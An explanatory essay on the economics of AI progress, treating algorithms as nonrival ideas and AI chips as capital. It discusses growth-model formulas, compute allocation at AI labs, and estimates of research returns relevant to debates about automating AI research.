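# Software as Ideas and Chips as Capital: An Economic Decomposition of AI Progress

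## Ideas, capital and the two inputs to AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad sources: better algorithms, which get more useful work out of a given amount of computing, and more and better chips, which supply more computing. Economists have reason to treat the two separately because they grow in different ways. An algorithm is an idea, so once somebody has found it, every chip in the world can run it at the same time. Chips are capital, like lathes or delivery vans. Somebody has to buy each one, it can do only one job at a time, and after some years it fails or is no longer worth the electricity it uses.

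Davidson, Halperin and colleagues built the fullest model based on this division in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a May 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They wanted to know when using AI in research would make growth accelerate without limit. Most of the model's parts come from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades, and are older than the present AI industry.

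### Rival and nonrival goods

The most important of these parts is the distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) calls a good rival if one firm or person using it prevents another from using it, and nonrival if one user does not limit the next at all.

Running a trained AI model involves both kinds. The model is a file of numbers, known as weights, which developers set during training. A company can copy the file to a second data centre and use it to answer customers from both at once. But a rack of chips that is answering customers cannot also run an experiment for the research team. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its computing in its October 2026 share prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and added that customers wanted more of it than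 there was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes both statements.

Model weights are stored on physical disks, but they can still be treated as nonrival in Romer's sense. He treated nonrivalry as an idealisation, and a good one because copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. He contrasted a design with a person's ability to add, which is rival because training a second person costs as much as training the first, and a person who can add cannot be in two places at once. AI separates a skill from the physical resources needed to use it, which are joined in a human worker. Anyone who holds the file containing the skill can copy it, but each running copy needs its own share of chips.

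Excludability is separate from rivalry. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on the good, the law and the available technology. Romer's example was program code, which an owner can protect by a legal ban on copying or by encryption. A secret training algorithm is nonrival, because the company could share it with every competitor and still use it, but excludable, because the company can keep it secret. A training method in a published paper is nonrival and, for practical purposes, nonexcludable. Model weights can be excludable or nonexcludable, since some developers keep them on their own servers and others release them for download.

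Developers can rarely exclude competitors from their ideas completely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list the routes by which AI ideas reach competitors: publications, rumours, training on a leading model's output, studying how that model behaves, and simply knowing that something works. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This lag is at most a rough measure of how long secrecy lasts, because a developer can also fall behind for lack of chips.

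### Doubling the factory and doubling the design

Nonrivalry has a consequence for production that Romer derived in a few lines. Let X stand for all the rival inputs to some process (buildings, machines, workers, materials) and A for the ideas it uses. Output is F(A, X). Suppose a firm builds an exact copy of its factory across the road and staffs it with equally good workers. Output should double. The firm did not have to invent the product a second time, so A has not changed:

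F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X).

Now suppose the firm also doubles A. As long as better ideas are of any use, output must rise further:

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Production therefore has constant returns to the rival inputs alone and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together. Romer illustrated this with a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive and makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory and another 100 workers would double the storage it produces. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have developed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling all the inputs, to two factories, 200 workers and 20,000 hours of engineering, would therefore triple the storage it produces.

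In this example, doubling the engineering made the drive only one and a half times as large, yet output still more than doubled. Production can therefore have increasing returns even when research has diminishing returns. The replication argument shows only that output more than doubles. How much more depends on how hard the next idea is to find.

The same argument applies to AI. A company whose data centre handles a million requests a day could handle two million with a second identical data centre and a copy of the weights. If its researchers also halved the computing that each request needs, it could handle four million. The argument requires X to include every rival input. For an AI company, these are chips, data centres and power, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) counts under compute, as well as the staff who run the site. A shortage of electricity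 may stop a company from building the second data centre, but Romer pointed out that this does not affect the argument, which is about what would happen to output if the inputs did double.

In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work written after he shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, Jones (2019) argues that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, whereas machines have to be shared out. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive.

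If a firm sells at the cost of producing one more unit, and each rival input earns what its last unit adds to output, those payments use up the entire revenue and leave nothing to pay for the design. A firm that pays for research therefore has to charge more than its running cost, which requires some power over price and hence at least partial exclusion of competitors. Anthropic's revenue is well above its running cost. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware, which left about 85 cents of every dollar for research and everything else. Part of that margin is probably a scarcity return on chips rather than a reward for ideas, because Anthropic had bought much of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead and then met more demand than it could serve. Romer made the same reservation about profits in general, noting that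 some of what looks like payment for knowledge is the ordinary return to a rival input in short supply.

### Capital and the balanced growth path

Capital is whatever an economy has produced in order to produce other things with it over several years. Investment adds to the stock and depreciation takes away from it. Jones gives the standard equation, which goes back to Robert Solow's growth model of 1956:

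change in K = sY − δK.

K is the capital stock, Y is output, s is the share of output invested, and δ is the share of the capital stock that drops out of use each year.

In a hypothetical country, the stock of chips can do 100 units of computing, and a fifth of it fails or is retired each year. If buyers install 30 new units a year, the stock grows by 10% in the first year, to 110 (100 − 20 + 30), then by about 7%, to 118, and then by about 5%, to 124.4. It levels off at 150 units, because a fifth of 150 is 30 and all the new chips go to replacing old ones. To keep the stock growing at 10%, buyers have to increase their investment by 10% a year too, to 33 units in the second year and 36.3 in the third.

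When it does, the country is on a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at a constant rate, though not necessarily the same one. Suppose that chips improve so that each dollar buys 4% more computing every year. Spending then has to rise by only about 5.8% a year to buy 10% more computing each year and keep the stock growing at 10%. These rates can continue indefinitely as long as the economy can finance the spending.

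Solow's model showed that accumulating ordinary capital cannot by itself keep output per person growing. Each additional machine per worker adds less output than the last, and the next investment has to come out of that output. In Romer's theory, ideas sustain the growth. Economists use the balanced path, on which growth rates are constant, as a baseline for asking whether a change such as machines that do research would raise those rates to a new constant level or make them climb year after year.

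### Training, inference and research

AI companies use their chips mainly for training, inference and research. Training compute sets a model's weights. Inference compute runs a finished model, for instance to answer a customer. Research compute goes into experiments, such as small-scale trial runs, tests of new methods and models that are never released. Accounts of AI often treat training and research compute as one category, and most of the money goes to research compute.

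Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion. The same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, whose share listings had disclosed their spending, gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The agreement is suggestive because the companies are so different, but the estimates are very uncertain. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

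Anthropic's later figures show a similar pattern, though they don't separate training from research. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, down from 44% a year before. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This internal use slightly blurs the line between inference and research, since a model that writes code for the research team is running inference for research.

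The three uses produce different things. A final training run is the clearest case of capital producing something nonrival. For GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, occupied for 90 to 165 days. No other project could use those chips during that time, but the run produced a file that OpenAI could copy at will. Experiments also yield knowledge that any number of later projects can use. Inference mostly yields an answer for one customer, and the next answer takes more chip time. A trained model's weights are thus a product of both algorithms and training compute, so classifying the model only as software would leave out the chips used to train it.

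Analysts also use the H100 as a unit of computing power. Companies own chips of many makes and ages, so analysts convert them into the number of H100s that could do the same computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Counting chips, or the dollars spent on them, would mix old and new machines of very different power.

### Two ideas and one stock of capital

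In this decomposition, software (the level of AI algorithms) is an idea, and the chip stock (all installed AI chips, counted by their computing capacity) is capital. Chip quality, the computing capacity that one unit of investment buys, is a second idea. Any number of assembly lines can use the same chip design, and Romer listed chip designs among his examples of nonrival inputs. But a better design adds computing capacity only through new purchases and doesn't improve chips already installed. Economists call this investment-specific technical change, and the standard model of it, by Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, dates from the 1990s.

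In the invented country with 100 units of computing, suppose a new algorithm doubles the useful work that each unit yields. Next year's 110 units then do what 220 would have done before. Suppose instead that a new chip design doubles the computing that a dollar buys. The same spending then brings in 60 new units instead of 30, so next year's stock is 140 units instead of 110. The software advance doubles the work the country can get from its chips next year, while the chip advance raises it by 27%, with further gains as buyers replace the old machines.

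Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek first set this out under the name "software-hardware model" in a talk of April 2025. Their slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), open with a passage from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that automating AI research would be enough to start an intense feedback loop. To test that claim, the economists extended a standard growth model by assuming that AI takes over some share of the tasks people do and that the work AI can do is the product of software and hardware. Halperin and others had already studied whether an explosion in machine intelligence would lead to one in economic output, in a 2024 study cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

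The slides describe hardware as "just another form of capital" and software as "like ideas". In the notation, the symbol for chips has a label for the sector that uses them, since chips used in a factory are not available to a laboratory. The symbol for software has no such label because one level of software serves every sector at once. This treats software as completely nonrival, which leaves out the secrecy and four-month lags of the actual industry.

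In a later column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, gave the practical reason for separate treatment: different research efforts and different investments determine the stock of compute and the progress of algorithms, and both have been growing fast. (Korinek had by then moved to the Anthropic Institute; the column notes that he did the research while at the University of Virginia.)

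The 2026 NBER paper multiplies only new purchases by chip quality, whereas the closing equations in the slides from the 2025 talk also multiply the whole installed stock by it. Taken literally, that second multiplier would let a better design speed up chips that a company had bought years earlier, which only software can do.

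## How software and chips combine into AI labour

In the 2026 paper the chip stock already reflects chip quality, so the formula for AI labour needs only two factors. Davidson and colleagues write the work that AI does in use i as

C_i = K_H,i × S.

K_H,i is the compute assigned to that use, and S is the level of software, which all uses share. The K_H,i add up to the whole chip stock, K_H.

### Dividing the chips

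Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, of which 60 serve customers and 40 run AI for research. Let S be 1, so that each unit of compute does one unit of work. An algorithm that doubles S raises the work done for customers from 60 to 120 and the work done in research from 40 to 80, without taking compute from either. If managers instead move 10 units of compute from customers to research, research gains 10 units of work and customers lose 10. To get 80 units of research work without better software, they would have to move two thirds of the compute that serves customers.

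The actual split of compute spending between research and inference varies a good deal. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 to 40. It calls the figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and only $9 million on inference.

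The formula assumes managers can move compute freely between uses, but in practice they sometimes can't. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack the operational control to switch that capacity to research. Price largely determines how compute is divided among customers. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of the best models for those willing to pay and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Better software reduces the effect of the shortage, since future small models should quickly match today's best.

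### Growth and returns to scale

For the whole chip stock the formula is C = S × K_H. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln C = ln S + ln K_H, and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of C = growth of S + growth of K_H.

The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates. Annual percentages add up only when they are small, and AI's are large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If software also doubled every year, AI labour would grow 6.6-fold a year. Adding the percentages (230% and 100%) would give only 4.3-fold, which is much too low. Adding the logarithms gives the correct total (1.19 + 0.69 ≈ 1.89), and software accounts for 37% of it.

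The growth of AI labour in a single use has a third term, the growth of that use's share of the chips. Suppose that in the invented country the stock of chips doubles to 200 units, S doubles to 2, and managers raise research's share from 40% to 50%. Research then gets 100 units of compute, which provide 200 units of AI labour, five times as much AI labour as before (2 × 2 × 1.25).

Doubling the chips alone doubles AI labour. Doubling chips and software together quadruples it:

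(2S) × (2K_H) = 4 × S × K_H.

Romer's replication argument required only that output more than double when ideas and rival inputs both double. Here output exactly quadruples. Doubling S doubles the work by definition, because S measures work per unit of compute, but the assumption that doubling compute also doubles the work could be wrong. Romer's argument makes this assumption seem safe for answering customers, but in research, twice the work need not bring twice the discoveries.

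Nor does four times the AI labour mean four times the output. In their 2025 slides, Davidson and colleagues combine AI labour with human labour L in each sector as

effective labour = L^(1−f) × C^f,

where f is the automation share, the fraction of the sector's tasks that AI performs. If AI performs half the tasks, quadrupling C doubles effective labour. If it performs 5% of them, effective labour rises by about 7%.

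### What the software level measures

Davidson and colleagues define S by how much a finished model can do with a given amount of inference compute, so doubling S doubles the model's output on a task. If a model can check 1,000 invoices an hour on one rack of chips, doubling S lets it check 2,000 on the same rack. Their economic model leaves out training.

That omission credits software with some of the contribution of chips. Running a known algorithm on a larger training cluster may produce a model that does more work per unit of inference compute, which raises S without any new idea. The effect could be large, since Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. The omission can also understate software progress, because a method that halves the cost of training but produces the same model leaves S unchanged.

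A single S also implies that software improves equally fast at every task. According to the same Epoch AI summary, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test. These are the prices users pay, so they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. But cheaper chips lower the cost of every task, and thinner margins seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold spread. S is probably best read as an average across tasks on which software improves at very different speeds.

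A related problem is that measuring K_H in raw operations can miss improvements in chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents (models that work through a long series of steps on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who counts only raw operations would see 1.8 times as much work per unit of compute and might credit software with the whole increase. To the extent that newer chips are better suited to running agents, the gain belongs in K_H.

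The formula has a general version in which several technologies feed software. Model design, the code that serves customers and the methods for curating training data may each advance on their own. A simple way to write this is

S = A₁^γ₁ × A₂^γ₂ × …,

where each A is the level of one technology and each exponent γ is the percentage by which software improves when that technology improves by 1%. The growth of S is then the sum of the technologies' growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent. With two technologies that both have an exponent of 1, doubling them and the chips raises AI labour eightfold. The fourfold result thus depends on treating software as one thing that doubles once.

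### Can more compute replace better algorithms?

In the product formula, more compute can always make up for worse software, and at a fixed rate. If the software is half as good, twice the compute does the same work, whatever the task and however large the system. For example, 100 units of compute with software quality S at 1 do the same work as 50 units with S at 2, or 1,000 units with S at 0.1.

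Some problems do not work this way. To find the shortest route for a van visiting 10 addresses, a program that tries every order has to check 3.6 million of them. A better method, which stores the best partial routes and builds on them, needs roughly 100,000 steps, so it is worth about 35 times more compute. With 20 addresses it is worth about six billion times more, and no company could buy that many chips. The exchange rate between algorithms and compute therefore depends on the size of the problem, and hard enough problems can only be solved with the better algorithm.

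For language models there is some statistical evidence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer. They measured scores in log-odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones). If ten times the compute adds β to the log-odds, and some software advantage adds δ, then the advantage is worth as much as multiplying compute by

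M = 10^(δ/β).

This is the product formula applied to training. It requires β to be the same for small and large models, because otherwise the same software would be worth different amounts of compute. Among 122 models from major developers, β was 1.10 for the half with less training compute and 0.47 for the half with more. A software improvement that added 0.3 to the log-odds would therefore be worth 1.9 times the compute for a small model and 4.4 times for a large one.

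I would not read too much precision into this gap, would be the natural caution of a statistician with 61 models in each half.

The difference could also come from how the test spreads out scores near the top, or from errors in the compute figures, which are outside estimates for many closed models. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in β over time, which supports the simple form. Their data cover only training compute and exclude models that reason at length before answering, so they apply to the inference formula only by analogy. The product seems a fair approximation for modest changes in either factor but a doubtful one for very large changes, especially because some algorithms help only at large scale.

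### When each firm has its own software

Using a single S for the whole economy assumes that every chip runs the best available software. If each firm j has its own software level, S_j, total AI labour is the sum over firms of S_j × K_H,j.

Suppose five firms each own 20 units of compute and have an S of 1. If one firm doubles its S and keeps the discovery secret, total AI labour rises from 100 to 120. It would rise to 200 if the firm shared the discovery. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If software were initially equally good everywhere, a secret doubling at OpenAI would add only 10% to 15% to the world's AI labour.

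How much this matters depends on how long secrets last and how fast software improves. If followers are four months behind, roughly the lag of the best downloadable models, and software doubles every year, their S is about 21% below the leader's. If software improves tenfold a year, the same lag puts their S at less than half the leader's. A single S is therefore a tolerable simplification when progress is moderate, but a poor one when it is very fast.

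When firms have separate software levels, total AI labour also depends on who owns the chips. With one S for all firms, moving compute between them leaves the total unchanged. If one firm has an S of 2 and another has an S of 1, moving 10 units of compute from the second to the first adds 10 units of AI labour. Chip owners can share in this gain by running the better firm's model for customers, much as cloud companies do. This lets a firm's software run on chips it does not own while its methods stay secret. Epoch AI points out that followers also save on research, because what they learn from the leaders lets them skip many costly experiments.

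Mertens and colleagues estimated that, relative to small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its training compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms whose secrets matter most at the frontier, the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. Efficiency also varies widely within firms. After allowing for release period, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. On a mathematics test the ratio was 186. Some of this variation presumably reflects models built for particular subjects, and it suggests that even one S per firm is too coarse.

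### A wider meaning of hardware and software

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, use the same two words for a different division. They reason from physics that producing anything takes physical action, which needs energy, and instructions, which are information. Hardware performs the action and software supplies the instructions. In a bakery, the baker's arms and the oven are hardware, while the recipe in the baker's head and the oven's control program are software.

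| | Davidson and colleagues | Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought | Labour | Software |
| Human physical work | Labour | Hardware |
| Ovens, lathes, vans | Ordinary capital | Hardware |
| AI chips | Chip stock | Hardware, and a factor in digital software |
| AI algorithms | Software | A factor in digital software |
| Better chip designs | A separate technology | More hardware |

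The product formula also appears in this framework, where digital software is A × ψ × χK. Here A is general technological knowledge, ψ is the skill of the algorithms, K is physical capital and χ is the share of it that consists of compute. χK corresponds to the chip stock and A × ψ to S. Compute therefore counts twice, as machinery and as what digital software runs on. Growiec and colleagues assume that software spreads to all available compute, setting aside the legal and economic barriers to copying it. Using an economy-wide S involves much the same assumption.

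The main difference is that, in the framework of Growiec and colleagues, hardware and software as a whole are complements, so neither can make up for a lack of the other indefinitely. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 for complements. Growiec and colleagues set it at 0.83 for the United States between 1968 and 2019. They calibrated this value, along with others, so that the model would roughly match average growth, labour's share of income and the pay gap between mental and manual work, and did not estimate it directly.

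In the 2025 slides of Davidson and colleagues, effective labour and ordinary capital combine with an elasticity of 1. The difference between this and the 0.83 of Growiec and colleagues hardly matters for small changes. With the calibrated values of Growiec and colleagues, doubling all software while hardware stays fixed raises output by 46%. In the slides' equation, with a labour share of 0.6 and AI performing every task, doubling AI labour raises output by 52%. A millionfold increase raises output about 41-fold in the first case and 4,000-fold in the second. With an elasticity of 0.83, output also cannot exceed about 61 times its starting level, however good the software becomes. Neither millionfold estimate is very reliable, since software in the American data grew less than sixfold in half a century.

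Over that period, human thought and digital software were also complements, with a calibrated elasticity of 0.36. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider two future cases. If AI can take over every mental task, people and digital software become substitutes, and output eventually rises in proportion to physical capital, including compute. If some essential tasks still need a person, human thought limits output no matter how much AI labour the chips supply. Lasting growth then has to come from technology that makes people better at those tasks.

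## How software progress is produced

The product formula takes the level of software as given. Research raises that level, and economists describe how with an ideas production function, an equation that gives the growth of a technology from the effort going into research and the level already reached. Most formal work on AI progress uses the form that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Applied to software, it is

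dS/dt = v × R^λ × S^(1−β).

Here dS/dt is the speed at which S rises at a given moment, R is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and v is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress this month. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the proportional growth rate:

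growth of S = v × R^λ × S^(−β).

If β is 0.5, a team of constant size improves its software at half the original percentage rate once the software is four times as good. If β is 0, the percentage rate never falls. Romer assumed this in his 1990 model, along with a λ of 1. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas still help researchers, since the absolute improvement each month grows as S rises, but it grows proportionally less than S.

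### The steady rate of growth

Software grows at a constant rate only if the gain from additional researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and S^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of S. Setting the two equal gives

growth of S = (λ/β) × growth of R.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. The constant v and the number of researchers affect how good the software is at any time, but its long-run growth rate depends only on r and on how fast research effort grows. If β is above 0, progress therefore slows in a field that stops hiring.

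If the number of researchers in a field doubles every year, software improves 1.74-fold a year when r is 0.8 and 2.46-fold when r is 1.3. After five years, it is 16 times as good in the first case and about 90 times as good in the second. For steady progress, research effort must grow 2.38-fold with each doubling of software when r is 0.8 and 1.70-fold when r is 1.3. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, therefore take about 5,800 times the original number of researchers in the first case and about 200 times in the second.

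Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r through such doublings and applies it to a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In that future, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce. If λ is 1, each software doubling takes 19% longer than the last when r is 0.8, and 15% less time when r is 1.3.

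Fields with the same r can still respond differently to an increase in staff. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5 in one field, and λ is 0.8 and β is 1 in another, then r is 0.8 in both. If each field doubles its staff once, progress immediately speeds up by 32% in the first and 74% in the second. In both fields, software eventually becomes 1.74 times as good as it would have been without the hiring, but the second field approaches that level about twice as fast. This matters for measurement because a field with a low β can spend many years away from its steady rate of progress.

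### Evidence from a chess engine

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of a technology by the growth of the research behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful methods and found that it can be badly wrong.

Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured software efficiency by how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They counted a gain of about 99 points in Elo, the usual scale of playing strength, as a doubling of efficiency. On the advice of one of Stockfish's major contributors, they measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing changes to the engine. They ended up with a daily series for research effort and 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

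Progress over those years was uneven, with a large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random movements to the Jones equation, including occasional upward jumps, and searched for the parameter values that made the observed history most likely. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimates varied.

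They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is only a little more than one standard error away, so it is consistent with the data. The shortcut would put r at 2.4, because efficiency had grown by 55% a year and testing by 23%. At the fitted values, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency, so Stockfish's efficiency was still growing far faster than its steady rate, and that growth was gradually slowing.

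There is some evidence that testing drove the progress. A model in which inputs have no effect (λ = 0) fits the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations, the one with inputs assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times as much probability. That is a modest margin for so much data, and causation could run the other way if volunteers run more tests when they have promising ideas to try. The researchers looked for an outside influence on testing that would separate the two effects but did not find a usable one.

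Even so, Stockfish is a much better case for estimating these parameters than the American economy, for which the same approach gives an r of about 0.25. The number of American researchers and productivity rose so nearly in step between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data pin down λ and β separately only about as well as three independent observations would. The data are even consistent with a λ of 0, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. If one accepts that research matters at all, the ratio r is much easier to estimate than either exponent.

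### Other kinds of software

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress. They estimated the number of researchers by counting people with published papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic work. Because a single rate cannot determine several parameters, they began with a wide range of plausible values for r, from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

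| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system through trial and reward, and here it is more efficient when the system needs less practice. Satisfiability solvers look for variable values that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints.

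All four medians are above 1, but the intervals are wide, and only the one for satisfiability solvers excludes 1. That estimate also has perhaps the weakest basis. Its two-year doubling time combines the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The intervals also assume that the Jones equation is correct and that authors are the right measure of effort, and one data point per field is too little to check either assumption.

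### Frontier AI

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the same method to language models, again using published papers to measure research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For language models, the whole 90% interval lies above 1. This confirmation is only partly independent, since Ho worked on both sets of estimates and two of the three fields are the same.

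Ho and Whitfill are doubtful about the figures. They point out that earlier work estimates λ to be above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the immediate speed of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers can get in each other's way. They hope that r is still roughly right even when its two parts are not, as the American productivity data suggest is possible.

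Paper counts are also a poor measure of the work behind a language model. Many of the people who build one publish nothing, and some ideas come from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers that came largely from computer vision research. But counting every vision paper would include much work that never helped language models.

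To get round this, Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the continuously compounded growth of its compute spending at 1.3 a year, of its staff at 0.85, and of efficiency in training language models at 1.1. (These correspond to yearly increases of about 3.7-fold, 2.3-fold and threefold.) They weighted compute by its share of research spending, about 0.67, and staff by the rest:

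growth of R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15.

Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. This calculation uses the shortcut that failed for Stockfish, so it is reliable only if frontier software has been growing at its steady rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for constant growth quite weak and think that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped growth up.

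### Why laboratories' inputs are hard to measure

Even the spending share in this estimate is uncertain. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity and using a broader definition of research raises it to about 75%. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute that year would raise it to 88% with the original $700 million in salaries, and r would then be about 0.88. The range for r is fairly narrow, but the estimates of compute spending behind it differ by a factor of five.

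A larger difficulty is deciding whose research to count. OpenAI's researchers read academic papers and learn from competitors, and none of that effort appears in its payroll. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. But outside ideas may contribute little if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu assembled figures on labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. This widens the sample but leaves out universities.

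Counting staff has also become less informative because AI now does part of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI carried out by itself, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. An analyst who counts only people will underestimate the growth in research effort and therefore overestimate r.

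Laboratories hold most of the data that could settle these questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data that companies could feasibly publish. Its top priorities are the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory and the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models that do research. The list also includes direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. The spending figures would let analysts weight each input by its cost, which Ho and Whitfill had to do using a rough budget for one company.

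### The choice of r in the NBER paper

Davidson and colleagues set r for software near 1 in their 2026 model, which is a reasonable middle value. The estimate with the best data, for Stockfish, is about 0.8. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs is slightly below 1, and those based on papers are mostly above 1. None is precise enough to justify choosing 0.8 or 1.3 instead.

The model also has the number of software researchers growing by 110% a year. Nobody counted these researchers. The figure comes from turning the steady-growth equation round:

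growth of R = growth of S / r.

When r is 1, research effort must have grown as fast as software. Software growth of 110% a year means a tripling each year if the rate is continuously compounded, which is also the growth in training efficiency that Ho and Whitfill use. With the same software growth, an r of 0.8 would imply that research effort grew by 138% a year, or fourfold, and an r of 1.3 would imply 85%, or 2.3-fold.

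The last figure happens to match the growth of OpenAI's staff. An analyst who counted staff as the only research input could conclude that r is 1.3, while one who also counted compute would get a value just below 1. The 110% is therefore not evidence that r is 1, because a different r would have implied a different number of researchers. The 110% also depends on frontier software being on its steady path. If the field is still slowing towards that path, as Stockfish was, research effort has grown more slowly than the equation implies.

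### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. Whether they apply to AI researchers depends partly on whether the Jones equation still holds when growth is much faster. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automated research could multiply the workforce many times within a few years, and there are no data on λ under those conditions.

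The equation also implies that, with any λ above 0, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in an afternoon. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much additional researchers can achieve at any moment. Ho and Whitfill consider this version more realistic but harder to estimate.

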